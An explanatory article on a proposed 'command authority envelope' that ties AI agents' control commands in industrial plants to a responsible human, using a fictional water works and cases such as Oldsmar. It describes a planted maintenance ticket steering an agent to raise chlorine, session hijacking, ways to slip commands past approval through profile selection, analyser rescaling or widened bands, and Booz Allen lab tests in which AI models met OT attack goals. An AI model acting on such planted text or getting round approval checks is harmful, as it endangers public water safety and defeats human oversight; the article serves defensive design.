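# Binding an AI agent's commands to a responsible human in industrial control systems: what a command authority envelope must carry

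## How a command reaches a physical process, and what the envelope adds

A command authority envelope is a signed data structure that travels with a command to an industrial control system and records on whose authority an agent issued it. Industrial control systems are the computers, networks and devices that run physical processes such as water treatment, power grids and pipelines. They are often classed in the literature as operational technology (OT), a slightly wider term that also covers building management and fire control. An agent here is software, usually built on an AI model, that issues commands to such a system.

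When a person changes a chemical dose from a control room, the login and the shift roster usually show who did it. When an agent changes the dose, a valid machine credential can show which software sent the command without showing which human was responsible for it. *Consented and Attributable Agent Authority for Operational-Technology Control Actions* (Morrison and Whiteside, 2026), a work in progress, proposes the envelope as a way to close that gap.

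### One setpoint change, from screen to pump

In this fictional example, a small water works disinfects its water with chlorine. Its setpoint, the target chlorine concentration in water leaving the site, is 1.8 milligrams per litre (mg/L). The plant permits any setpoint from 1.5 to 2.2 mg/L. On a hot afternoon, when chlorine decays faster in the pipes, the shift supervisor, Tom Okafor, decides to raise the setpoint to 2.0 mg/L.

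Okafor types the number into an operator screen, or human-machine interface. The screen is part of the supervisory software, often called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which gathers readings from across the plant and sends instructions to the equipment. The software checks that Okafor's login is allowed to change this value and that 2.0 is within the range it accepts. Then it sends a short message to the controller, a small, rugged computer wired to the instruments and machinery. Most such controllers are programmable logic controllers, or PLCs.

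Many plants send that message in Modbus, a protocol from the 1970s. A Modbus write contains a device address, a code that means "write", the number of a memory register and the new value. That value might be 200 if the plant stores chlorine in hundredths of a milligram. The message has no field for Okafor's name. Morrison and Whiteside point out that Modbus and similar protocols authenticate a command largely by its position on the network. In a plain installation, any machine that can reach the controller can write to the register.

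From here on the controller works alone. It repeatedly reads the chlorine analyser, compares the reading with the setpoint and adjusts the speed of the dosing pump. While the reading and the setpoint were both 1.8, there was nothing to correct. Now that the setpoint is 2.0, the controller finds a shortfall of 0.2 and speeds up the pump. The extra chlorine takes some minutes to reach the analyser, and as the reading climbs the controller slows the pump. Okafor changed only the setpoint, not the pump speed, and the controller will keep acting on that setpoint until somebody changes it again. A wrong setpoint therefore causes harm without any further command.

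Two kinds of protection limit the harm. An interlock is a condition that the controller or the wiring enforces regardless of the setpoint. For example, the dosing pump stops when no water is flowing past the injection point. A safety system is separate from the controller, with its own sensor, logic and valve, and shuts off the chlorine if the concentration passes a fixed limit. Anything meant to bring the process to a safe state, or keep it there, counts as a safety function.

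Engineers also divide the network itself. Under IEC 62443, the main international series of security standards for industrial control, they group equipment with similar security needs into zones, and the communication path between zones is called a conduit. At the water works, the screen and the supervisory server form one zone, and the controller, analyser and pump form another, so Okafor's message crosses a conduit on its way down. The plant blocks all traffic between zones except what it has explicitly allowed, as Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, explained in *Food Engineering*'s *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*. Commands from above have to cross the conduit, so it is the obvious place to check them.

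### What AI agents do in plants in 2026

In most plants that use AI, the software reads data and proposes changes, and a person in Okafor's role still makes them. An article from the IEEE Computer Society places most industrial agent deployments in the earliest phase of a slow progression, where agents watch conditions and flag anomalies for human review. Timo Lindfors, who heads the network business of the IT firm Advania, told the Finnish trade outlet ETN that he knew of no industrial site in Finland where AI changes the network without human approval. He added that in many critical plants, a second expert must check even a human expert's change before it is made. Lindfors was talking about network management, but this last point also matters for chlorine setpoints.

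In a 2026 survey of industrial organisations by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training and research organisation, 37 percent had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control (Help Net Security, *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one*, 2026). Of the AI deployments in operation, 26 percent could send values or instructions into the control system, usually through the cloud. Another 26 percent of respondents with such deployments did not know whether theirs could, so at most about half could rule it out. This uncertainty arises because an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor each supply a piece, and none of them documents what the combination can do.

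These numbers cover AI of every kind, including optimisation software that nobody would call an agent, and a system that can write may rarely do so. The SANS Institute also presented the findings jointly with OPSWAT, which sells security products for such plants. A second survey, which Takepoint Research ran with vendor sponsorship, asked about agents by name, though only for security work. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that 5.0 percent of respondents had agentic AI in production for a security function and 16.2 percent had a pilot or proof of concept. Only 11.9 percent had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operation. So AI does write in some plants, though this is the exception, and a fair number of operators could not say whether it happens in theirs.

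Official guidance also favors caution. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It divides a plant into levels: field devices such as pumps and sensors at level 0, controllers at level 1, supervisory software and operator screens at level 2, site-wide systems at level 3, and business networks above. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3. Large language models typically work in the business networks, where they may use data exported from the plant. The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the plant network over designs that let an AI system reach in. They advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and they write that large language models "almost certainly should not be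 used to make safety decisions". They also recommend that logs record the AI under an identity distinct from ordinary machine and user identifiers, which comes close to the envelope's subject.

Six agencies, led by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), followed in May 2026 with advice specifically on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They suggest that organisations also consider other remedies for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. On its page about the guidance, ASD's ACSC tells organisations to deploy agents incrementally and keep them to low-risk tasks. The December document is voluntary, and the SANS figures suggest that some plants have already gone further than either text recommends.

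For plants that do let AI write to the controller, Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, recommends placing checks between the two. According to Help Net Security, these would reject values outside equipment limits, cap how fast a value can change, flag anything outside the normal range and require a person to sign off on safety-related changes. Most of these checks apply only to the value being written. A range check can establish that 2.0 mg/L is tolerable, but it will accept that value from an agent nobody authorised just as it would from Okafor. The sign-off helps an investigator later only if it leaves evidence of who signed and for which command.

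### Hashes, signatures, nonces and logs

Morrison and Whiteside introduce no new cryptography. They build the envelope from existing parts, and four ideas are enough to follow how it works.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the digest. The same input always gives the same digest, but changing 2.0 to 3.0 in a command gives a completely different one. For the functions in current use, nobody knows a practical way to construct two inputs with the same digest. Someone who signs the digest of a command has therefore signed that command and no other.

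A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. Software makes the signature from the private key and a digest of the message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed those exact bytes. It does not show that the signer understood them or that the key had not been stolen. The checker also needs a reliable way to know whose public key it is.

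A signature alone does not stop an attacker from recording a signed command and sending it again a week later, because the signature is still valid. A nonce is a value that the sender uses only once, so the receiver can keep a list of the nonces it has seen and reject repeats. Morrison and Whiteside require a nonce together with a timestamp and a declared maximum age, so that the receiver can reject commands that are too old and does not have to keep every nonce forever.

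An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't allow edits to old ones. The log's operator periodically computes a single digest of all the entries and publishes it as a checkpoint. If someone later alters an old entry, a newly computed digest of those entries won't match the checkpoint that other people have kept. The operator can also issue a receipt, a compact proof that a particular entry is in the log, which a plant can check without a network connection. The log preserves false entries as well as true ones, so it is not evidence that the valve moved.

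### The five bindings

Suppose the water works installs an agent, DOSE-1, that monitors flow, temperature and chlorine readings and requests changes to the chlorine setpoint on the authority of Ana Ruiz, the operations manager. Ruiz is its principal, meaning the human, or the organisation acting through a human, on whose authority an agent acts. Okafor is the approver, the named human who signs off on one exact command when that command requires approval. The same person can hold both roles.

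A request from DOSE-1 is a control action if it would change the process, so reading the analyser does not count. Under the proposal, every control action from an agent carries an envelope with up to five parts, called bindings.

| Binding | Question it answers | At the invented water works |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Which software issued this command? | DOSE-1, by its signature on the request |
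| Principal reference | On which human's authority does the software act? | Ana Ruiz |
| Authorisation grant | Has that human permitted this agent to do this to this asset, and does the permission still hold? | Ruiz's signed and revocable permission for DOSE-1 to change the chlorine setpoint, with an expiry |
| Binding moment | Did a named human approve this exact command just before it took effect? | Tom Okafor's signature over the digest of the command, where the command needs one |
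| Audit record | Who did what, to which asset, when, and under which authority? | An entry in an append-only log that ties the other four together |

Morrison and Whiteside require all five only for the most consequential commands. They recommend human approval if DOSE-1 requests 2.0 mg/L, which is inside the permitted band, and require it if DOSE-1 requests 3.0 mg/L, which is outside.

The request follows the same path as Okafor's keystrokes. An enforcement point, a function on the conduit between the supervisory zone and the controller's zone, opens the envelope and checks each binding the command needs. If every binding is valid, the command goes on to the controller, in the simplest arrangement as an ordinary Modbus write. If a binding is missing, has expired or cannot be checked, the enforcement point refuses the command and the setpoint stays at 1.8. Engineers call this failing closed.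 It applies only to authority. Morrison and Whiteside forbid any design in which a safety function has to wait for an envelope, so the separate shut-off valve works as it did before.

They also assume that the plant must keep running through a long loss of outside connections. The enforcement point must therefore be able to check everything against keys and checkpoints it already holds, within stated limits on their age. The envelope doesn't establish whether 2.0 is a sensible dose, so the plant still needs its range checks.

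### The draft's history and standing

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. A draft expires after six months at most, and IETF practice is to cite it only as work in progress.

Blake Morrison, of the company Alter Meridian, wrote version 00 alone and dated it 3 July 2026. In it, Morrison (2026) reported inviting an unnamed chartered engineer to join as co-author and shape the parts on control protocols, risk and security. In version 01, dated 22 July, Morrison (2026) listed Christopher Whiteside as a contributor and asked for review by control engineers. Whiteside became the second author in version 02, dated 31 August. Neither later version gives Whiteside's qualifications, so it is unclear whether Whiteside is the engineer Morrison invited.

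Between versions, the "consent grant" became the authorisation grant. Version 00 accepted a record that a human had authorised the action, but version 02 requires the approver's own signature over a digest of the action, which an agent cannot produce by itself. Version 02 also added a rule for commands whose outcome nobody can determine, and another that prevents a used approval from being used again after the enforcement point restarts. Morrison and Whiteside credit Iman Schrock of EMILIA Protocol with finding both of those gaps. Schrock is a useful reviewer but has a stake in the envelope, having written the drafts for the approval receipts and one form of grant on which it relies.

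Version 02 is labelled "Independent Submission", a route to publication outside the IETF's consensus process, and its authors seek only informational status. Even if published this way, it will not be an IETF standard. It also depends on five other individual drafts, three by Morrison and two by Schrock. The authors acknowledge that these would delay publication until they are published themselves or the references change.

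No interoperable implementation of the envelope existed at the end of August, but some of its parts have running code. Schrock's project reports that one team's three versions, in JavaScript, Python and Go, agree on 193 test cases, and that an outside version in Rust passes some of them. The tests cover grants and receipts, but not whether an enforcement point on a conduit stops a bad command to a pump.

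As of early December 2026, there appears to be no version 03 and no published review by a control engineer from outside the project, the kind of review Morrison and Whiteside say their document most needs. The current version expires on 4 March 2027. It does not specify how to combine the five bindings into a single message, so two vendors could both follow it and still build envelopes that each other's equipment cannot read.

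## What a machine credential proves and what it leaves out

Of the envelope's five bindings, agent identity is the closest to existing practice. Cloud services routinely check which software is calling them, and Morrison and Whiteside use the same tools. In their design, the binding only identifies the machine that issued a command.

### How DOSE-1 would identify itself

DOSE-1 needs a key pair and an identifier that other equipment can look up. Where a plant can reach the public Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names, Morrison and Whiteside recommend looking the agent up there. The water works would publish DOSE-1's public key under a name in its own domain, so an auditor could find the key later without relying on the enforcement point.

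An ordinary DNS answer carries no proof of its origin. DNSSEC, a security extension to DNS, adds a chain of signatures. The root's operators sign for each top-level domain's key, the top-level domain's operators sign for the water works' key, and the water works signs its own records. Equipment that holds the root's public key can follow the chain down to DOSE-1's key. If the water works has not set up DNSSEC, the check fails and the enforcement point refuses the command.

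DOSE-1 signs each request with HTTP Message Signatures, a method for signing web requests that the IETF published in 2024. It lists the parts of the request that the signature will cover, such as the destination and a digest of the body, which contains the new setpoint. It then puts those parts into a fixed layout, adds the time and the name of its key, and signs the result. The enforcement point rebuilds the same layout from the request it received and checks the signature with DOSE-1's public key. The check fails if any listed part has changed.

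The signature protects only the parts on the list. If DOSE-1 left out the digest of the body, someone on the path could change 2.0 to 3.0 and the signature would still be valid. Morrison and Whiteside do not specify which parts an agent must sign, so a plant would have to agree on them with its vendor.

A valid signature shows that somebody or something able to use DOSE-1's private key signed the listed parts of this request. A valid DNSSEC chain also shows that whoever controls the water works' domain published the matching public key. Neither check rules out altered software on DOSE-1's server or shows that any human knew about the request.

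When the enforcement point has to rely on a stored copy of the key, a key the water works has withdrawn will keep working until someone updates the copy or the copy expires. Morrison and Whiteside concede that managing keys across many long-lived devices is still largely unsolved.

Adding information to the key does not necessarily identify a person. Sharif (2026), in *ATTP for Industrial Control Systems*, a work in progress, proposes that each agent carry a signed "passport" listing its capabilities, the network zones it may enter, its owner and a trust level. The trust level would also determine whether the agent may issue safety commands. In Sharif's example, the owner is a company, ACME Manufacturing Ltd. A similar passport for DOSE-1 would list the water works as its owner, which an investigator would already know. Another IETF effort, web-bot-auth, covers automated software that visits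 websites and deliberately leaves out any link between the software's key and a human.

### What control protocols establish about a sender

DOSE-1's signature stops at the enforcement point if the final link to the controller uses plain Modbus. Other control protocols carry some information about the sender, and the receiving device can check some of it.

| Protocol | Information about the sender | Can the receiver authenticate it? |
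|---|---|---|
| Modbus | None | No |
| DNP3 with Secure Authentication | A user number | Yes, with a secret key that both ends hold |
| OPC UA | A client application, a session and a user, who may be anonymous | Yes, when the session opens, if the plant has security switched on |
| IEC 61850 | A category of originator and an optional identifier | Not the fields themselves, which the client fills in |

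Modbus messages have no field for a sender, so a controller has nothing to authenticate. Clark and Chothia, in *A Comparison of Security ICS Communication Protocols*, describe a newer variant that runs Modbus inside TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic. If the plant issues certificates to the clients as well as the controllers, a controller can tell which client has connected. But encryption hides the traffic from the intrusion detection systems and data recorders that plants rely on, and Clark and Chothia expect this to remain an obstacle.

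DNP3, which is common at electricity and water utilities, has an optional extension called Secure Authentication. When a control centre sends an important command, the field device replies with a random challenge. The control centre computes a short code from the challenge, the command and a secret key belonging to one user number. The field device holds the same key, repeats the calculation and carries out the command only if the codes match. A match authenticates the user number. Clark and Chothia report that other researchers have used a formal model to prove several security properties of version 5 of the extension.

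The code is weaker as evidence for a third party. Both ends hold the key, so the field device could have produced the code itself. Sharif criticises the protocol for this and for how rarely plants deploy it. Only a list at the control centre links the user number to a person, and a utility can give each operator a number or use one for the whole control centre. If DOSE-1 had number 7, a field device could establish that user 7 sent the command, but nothing in the exchange would identify Ana Ruiz.

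OPC UA, a newer protocol that connects equipment from different makers, can carry a user's name. The client and server set up a secure channel using certificates. The client then opens a session and identifies its user by a password, a certificate or a token from a login service, though the standard also allows an anonymous user. The server attributes every write to the session's user, who does not sign the individual writes. According to *A Setpoint Write Is Not Actuation* (Das, 2026), another work in progress, OPC UA's signature authenticates the channel but does not authorize the particular act.

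This scheme works poorly for an agent. If DOSE-1 logs in as itself, the session does not identify Ruiz. If it logs in as Ruiz, the server cannot distinguish her own changes from the software's. Each OPC UA request has an optional text field that can record who started an action, but the client fills it in and the server cannot verify it.

Clark and Chothia rate OPC UA as the best choice among protocols that do not use TLS, because none of the devices they looked at run SSP-21, which has stronger properties. They also note that earlier researchers found a range of problems in OPC UA, some of which remain. Sharif adds that implementations often turn signing off to save processing time. Equipment labeled OPC UA therefore may not authenticate anybody.

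IEC 61850, the standard for electrical substations, lets a command, such as one to open a breaker, carry a category and an identifier for its originator. The categories distinguish, for instance, an operator at a remote control centre from an automatic function there, so a power company could mark an agent's commands as automatic. But the client fills in both fields and may leave the identifier empty. A companion standard, IEC 62351, can authenticate the connection and protect the message from changes in transit, but the client can still enter a false name. Das proposes including the category in the digest that authorises each command, which would stop anyone from changing the category afterwards but would not show whether it was correct when the client entered it.

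Encryption and authentication codes do not always identify a sender either. Clark and Chothia built a formal model of S7Comm-Plus, a Siemens protocol in which every message carries an authentication code once the session is open. The client engineering software has no long-term key, so a controller can verify that each message came from whoever opened the session, but not who that was.

Clark and Chothia consider agreement the crucial property of a control protocol. Agreement means that if a controller accepts a command as coming from a particular machine, that machine really sent it. Plants need this property, and many lack it. But agreement holds between two machines, so even a protocol that achieves it perfectly doesn't establish who instructed the sending machine.

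### Four problems that remain when the signature is valid

Suppose the water works gets all of this right, and every request from DOSE-1 arrives with a valid signature and a fresh key.

Several people may still share the credential. If Ruiz, Okafor and the night supervisor can all type instructions to DOSE-1, a request for 2.0 mg/L has the same signature whoever asked for it. The plant could record the instructions separately, but someone would then have to match the two sets of records by time, and the request itself would still not identify who asked for it. Sharing is common with ordinary logins too. Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* recounts examples that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave in 2024 from its inspections of water systems. At some systems, all staff shared one login, and others had never turned off access for former employees.

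Giving each supervisor a separate agent key would fix part of this but would mean more keys to manage. It would not stop text from misleading the agent. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when a party without the program's authority tricks it into using that authority. Language models are prone to this because they read instructions and information as one stream of text and do not reliably tell them apart. Das's list of threats includes text planted in a work order.

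Suppose DOSE-1 reads maintenance tickets. A ticket in a contractor's name says that the chlorine analyser reads too high and that the setpoint should go to 2.2 until someone replaces the analyser. The contractor may be mistaken, or someone else may have written the ticket to cause trouble. DOSE-1 requests 2.2 and signs the request, and the signature is genuine. A better key would not help, because the right software did send the command.

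The complete envelope helps only in part. Morrison and Whiteside acknowledge that a valid envelope proves authority but not intent, and that an agent under someone else's influence can do anything its grant covers. If the ticket had led DOSE-1 to request 3.0, the enforcement point would have required Okafor's signature, and he might have caught the mistake. A request for 2.2 is within the permitted band and could go through without him. Morrison and Whiteside write that their measures limit the damage here and guarantee that the action can be attributed. The guarantee of attribution seems too strong. The record would lead to DOSE-1 and to Ruiz, who never saw the ticket, and the plant would have to look elsewhere to find out who wrote it.

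A more ordinary problem is that an agent may have broader permissions than its task requires. Supervisory software often has only a few broad roles, such as operator and engineer. If the water works gives DOSE-1 the operator role so that it can change one chlorine setpoint, DOSE-1 can probably also stop a pump or change the dose of another chemical. The software would accept either command because DOSE-1's signature would be valid and its role sufficient.

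Sharif's passports narrow this somewhat by listing permitted zones, permitted protocols and a maximum number of writes per minute. In Sharif's worked example, an agent for one boiler has a general capability to write setpoints. The gateway makes twelve checks before it passes on a command, including that the agent has this capability and that the value is in a safe range. It doesn't check whether the agent may write to the particular register the command would change. A plant could add that check, but it would need a record of who may change what, which the authorisation grant is meant to provide.

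An intruder may also take over a session that is already open. Das observes that whoever holds a session can use it for every tag (named data point) it can reach. Suppose DOSE-1's server keeps a session open to the supervisory software. An intruder on that server doesn't need DOSE-1's password or key, because the software has already authenticated the session and will accept whatever comes through it.

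If every request must be signed separately, an intruder can't issue commands just by taking over an open session. A plant can also keep the private key in a hardware chip that never releases it. But software on the server normally has to be able to request signatures from the chip, so an intruder who controls the server may be able to request them too. This is a reason to require a signature from a key kept off the agent's server for the most consequential commands.

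### The Booz Allen laboratory tests

Tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton illustrate how far open sessions can reach. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, the firm built an isolated copy of a manufacturing plant in a laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, and gave AI models eight attack objectives. The copy had hundreds of office and industrial devices in separate network zones, including real controllers, a supervisory system, a motor drive and a robotic arm. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek trade report, dates the study to 6 October 2026 and says the firm used two advanced models, which it declined to name.

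The models received the network boundaries and, by InfoCom's account, some general direction, but no source code or engineering documents. They needed human approval before exploiting any weakness or taking any action with a physical effect. They met all eight objectives. In one run, it took just over 16 minutes to get from the outer boundary to actions inside the control zone. In another, a model found the robotic arm and moved it. Firewalls and separate zones slowed the models down, one controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented a remote motor start.

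During the test of the supervisory system, a model found a gateway that already had authenticated sessions open to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. The devices had accepted the gateway as a legitimate sender, so anyone who controlled the gateway could have sent them commands. If the devices check only who opened the session, they would accept those commands.

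Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* sets out several limits of the evidence. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services and chose the objectives and the environment, and nobody has yet repeated the tests independently. Because people approved each exploit and each physical action, the 16 minutes is not an estimate of how long an unsupervised system would need in a real plant.

The published accounts also do not describe any defence that required separate authority for each command. If the gateway had held the signing key, signed commands might have made little difference. An enforcement point between the gateway and the controllers would have been much harder to get past if it had checked for a human's signature that the gateway could not produce. This is an argument from the design and would need to be tested.

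### Oldsmar: a dangerous setpoint and no confirmed sender

On 5 February 2021, somebody or something changed the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida. According to CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*, an employee saw someone log in remotely at about 8 in the morning and thought little of it, because colleagues often did so. At about 1:30 in the afternoon, an employee watched the setting go from 100 to 11,000 parts per million and changed it back, and the water was unaffected.

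The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office called the event an unlawful intrusion in *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar’s Water Treatment Plant* (2021), and for two years officials cited it as a leading example of an attack on American infrastructure. In April 2023, the FBI said its investigation "was not able to confirm" that a targeted cyber intrusion had started the incident. Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023) reports that the statement followed questions about a talk by Al Braithwaite, the city manager at the time of the incident. Braithwaite called the incident a "non-event" and said FBI officials had told him their main theory was that the employee who reported the change had caused it by accident at the keyboard.

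The FBI said only that it could not confirm an intrusion, which does not rule one out. The theory about the employee comes from Braithwaite's account. CyberScoop notes that WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, had already raised the possibility of a mistake early on. An authorised person might have meant to enter 110 but failed to delete two zeros left on the screen, giving 11,000. The sheriff's office said in April 2023 that its case was still open.

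CISA's official advisory, *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility*, now contains both versions. Its summary begins by stating that unidentified cyber actors gained unauthorised access and ends by stating that the FBI could not confirm a targeted intrusion. The page's revision list stops in February 2021 and does not show when the last sentence of the summary was added.

The plant's access controls would have made the question hard to answer. An early federal report, which Massachusetts passed on in a *Notice to Public Water Suppliers*, found that all the plant's computers shared one password for remote access and appeared to have no firewall between them and the internet. A login record could not show which employee had used the password, or whether the user was an employee at all.

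Sharif claims that the proposed system of signed commands would have prevented the incident, because the gateway would have rejected the attacker's unsigned commands. This assumes that there was an attacker. If an employee mistyped 110 as 11,000, the command came from an authorised person at an authorised screen, and the proposed system would have signed it.

The claim is doubtful even if there was an intruder. By the early account, the intruder used desktop-sharing software to operate the plant's own computer, so the commands would have come from the same screen that the operators used. If that screen could sign commands for the operators, it could sign them for anyone controlling it remotely. Sharif also recommends gateways between the business network and the control network, but operator screens and controllers are both on the control side, so a command from the screen to the controller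 would not have passed through a gateway.

A gateway there might have blocked the remote desktop connection, since Sharif requires a signature on everything that crosses the boundary, but an ordinary firewall could have done that too. Sharif's gateway also checks that a value is in a safe range. Under either account of the incident, a range check at the controller would have rejected the value of 11,000, with or without signatures. CISA's advisory also recommends limiting the harm physically, for example by fitting a chemical pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose.

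The envelope covers commands from software agents, so it would not have applied at Oldsmar, where no agent was involved. Still, nothing there tied the change in dose to a particular person. If each operator had needed an individual key to approve a large change, the record would have shown whose key approved this one, or that none had. If a key had been used, investigators would still have had to rule out theft, but they could have started with its owner.

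### When identity and zoning may be enough

For much of the traffic in a plant, this extra evidence would serve no purpose. No human decides on each adjustment the controller makes to the dosing pump, so there is no decision to sign. The plant needs the readings to come from the right analyser and the controller to keep the pump within its limits. Morrison and Whiteside exclude such traffic, writing that their proposal is not a general mechanism for communication between machines in a plant running within its set boundaries. Das likewise keeps authority checks out of control loops, which run in milliseconds to tens of milliseconds.

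In their 2026 paper *Secure Deployment of Industrial Communication Protocols*, FieldComm Group, ODVA, OPC Foundation and PI, which maintain industrial protocols, recommend turning on a protocol's security features where a risk assessment calls for them. They accept that a plant may leave some features off to keep old equipment working, provided that the surrounding environment compensates for the missing protection. One of their examples is a network of five devices, a gateway and a controller, kept behind locked doors with no outside connection. An attacker who cannot reach the network cannot send it commands. The paper does not cover Modbus, but the organisations expect their reasoning to apply to other protocols.

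Scott Reynolds similarly told Food Engineering that a plant following the IEC 62443 standards, with their zones and conduits, "should have little risk from embedded AI".

This is persuasive for AI that doesn't need to send commands across zones, but DOSE-1 does. The water works has to let its commands through the conduit, and zoning then limits where they can go but doesn't establish who is responsible for them. Isolation is also less dependable than it looks on a network diagram. Clark and Chothia point out that attackers do get into these networks, and cite a measurement study that found a large amount of industrial control traffic on the public internet.

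It is unclear whether small changes by an agent need an envelope. Morrison and Whiteside say they wrote the proposal for actions such as an emergency stop, starting or stopping a process, or moving a setpoint outside its normal range. On that description, DOSE-1's request for 2.0 mg/L might not need one. Yet they also require the enforcement point to check every control action from an agent, and they require a principal and a grant even for a change inside safe limits. Most likely, the exclusion covers fixed control logic and the proposal applies to any request from an agent, however small, though the text would be clearer if it said so.

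A small works could reasonably decide that this is too much for changes between 1.5 and 2.2. It has one agent, and the worst value that agent can set is one the plant already permits. DOSE-1 could have its own account with access to that one setpoint, and the controller could enforce the band and limit how fast the value changes. A signed page in the operations manual could state that Ana Ruiz is responsible for what DOSE-1 does. This would probably work as long as the page stays accurate. It becomes unreliable when a second manager starts giving DOSE-1 instructions, or when Ruiz leaves and nobody closes the account, because DOSE-1's commands would look the same as before.

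## Sorting commands by consequence and keeping safety functions free

A small works may not need an envelope while its agent only adjusts the chlorine setpoint within the permitted band, but that changes once the agent can also stop the dosing pump. Morrison and Whiteside therefore base the required evidence on a command's risk class, which depends on what the command could do physically. The three classes are Observe, Adjust and State-change, and each plant decides which commands belong in which.

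### From hazard analysis to risk class

The decision is based on the plant's process hazard analysis, a safety review common in plants with dangerous processes. Engineers and operators go through the equipment piece by piece and ask what would happen if a flow, pressure or concentration were too high, too low or absent. They record the causes, consequences and existing safeguards. ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview of the IEC 62443 standards, lists existing hazard analyses among the inputs to a plant's first cybersecurity risk assessment. A plant that follows those standards can therefore start with the hazard analysis it already has.

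The analysis for the invented water works has one line for chlorine that is too low and another for chlorine that is too high. Low chlorine lets germs survive, and its causes include a low setpoint and a stopped pump. The works classifies each command by the worst credible consequence of any deviation the command could cause.

Before using the hazard analysis to sort commands by consequence, the works should remove credit for any safeguard that the sender of the command could also switch off. Hazard analyses mostly deal with accidents, so the team may count an alarm and an interlock as two safeguards because they rarely fail at the same time. If both run in the same controller, an intruder could disable them together.

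Once a command has a class, the proposal fixes what its envelope must carry.

| Binding | Observe | Adjust | State-change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Required | Required | Required |
| Principal reference | Optional | Required | Required |
| Authorisation grant | Optional | Required | Required |
| Binding moment | Optional | Recommended; the plant may require it | Required |
| Audit record | Required | Required | Required |

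The observe class covers reads, but only where a plant has chosen to apply the envelope to them. The adjust class covers changes within a range the plant has declared safe in advance. The state-change class covers anything with consequences for safety or reliability, such as opening a breaker. A plant may add finer classes in between. Six requests from DOSE-1 might sort as follows.

| Request | Class | Reason |
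|---|---|---|
| Read the chlorine analyser | Observe | Nothing in the process changes |
| Raise the setpoint from 1.8 to 2.0 mg/L | Adjust | The value is inside the permitted band |
| Raise the setpoint from 1.8 to 3.0 mg/L | State-change | The value is outside the band |
| Stop the dosing pump | State-change | Water would soon leave the site without enough chlorine |
| Switch dosing from automatic to manual | State-change | The controller would stop correcting the dose |
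| Raise the limit at which the shut-off valve closes | State-change | The change would weaken a safety function |

The requests for 2.0 and 3.0 send the same type of message to the same register, so the enforcement point cannot classify them without reading the value and checking it against the band. (The grant covers where the plant records the band.) Morrison and Whiteside give "a setpoint move within an interlocked range" as their example of an Adjust action. "Interlocked" implies that something other than the agent holds the value inside the range. If the limits of 1.5 and 2.2 existed only in a manual, it would be hard to justify treating 2.0 as Adjust.

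The works would do better to give DOSE-1 no means of changing the shut-off limit. CISA and its partner agencies list bypassing safety processes among the significant risks of putting AI into plants. Das at least requires that authority to switch an output on never count as authority to override an inhibit, a condition that keeps equipment from running.

Sharif sorts commands differently, largely by the type of equipment. Sharif's guidance for water utilities requires the highest trust level for every chlorine dosing command, whether the request is for 2.0 or 3.0. This is simpler to administer, since nobody has to maintain a band, but it treats a routine correction like a dangerous one.

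Morrison and Whiteside also recommend that plants align the classes with the Security Levels of IEC 62443, but it is not obvious how. According to ISAGCA, the four levels describe the threat a system should withstand, from casual or accidental misuse at level 1 to a skilled, motivated and well-funded group at level 4. A risk class instead describes the consequence of one command. Plants set a target level for a whole zone or conduit, and the requests for 2.0 and 3.0 cross the same conduit. The plant could base the conduit's level on the most consequential command that crosses it, but that level would not distinguish the two requests.

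### Downgrading a command to avoid approval

State-change commands need a person's signature, and people are busy, so there will be pressure to put commands in a lower class. Morrison and Whiteside forbid the enforcement point from downgrading a command to avoid a binding, and they allow no exceptions to the signature requirement. They also have the enforcement point assign the class, so it should ignore any label that DOSE-1 attaches to its own request.

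That rule can miss a command that changes a setpoint indirectly. Suppose the supervisory software stores dosing profiles, and one called "summer" contains a chlorine setpoint of 3.0. A request to select that profile includes no chlorine value, so a carelessly written table of classes might list it as Adjust. Das treats the download of a recipe, a stored set of values for a batch process, as a separate act and requires its digest to identify both the recipe and the unit that will run it. To classify the download, the enforcement point would also have to check the recipe's contents.

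A change to the analyser's scaling is harder to spot. If DOSE-1 multiplied every reading by 0.67, water with 3.0 mg/L of chlorine would show as about 2.0. The setpoint would stay at 2.0, well inside the band, while the controller dosed the water to 3.0. Any command that changes how a controller interprets its instruments should be classed by the worst dose it could produce.

The plant can also change which commands need approval by widening the band. Okafor may tire of signing requests for 2.3 and 2.4 and persuade the plant to widen the band to 3.0. A request for 3.0 is then an Adjust action, even though the enforcement point has downgraded nothing. Morrison and Whiteside leave the mapping to the plant, so their rule does not cover this case. The sensible protection is to require the plant to reopen the hazard analysis before changing the band, and to have someone who doesn't benefit from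 fewer approvals sign the change.

If the works instead put every setpoint change in the State-change class, Okafor would sign many harmless requests each shift and would probably read them less carefully. Widening the band somewhat may therefore be right, provided the hazard analysis supports it.

### Small changes that add up

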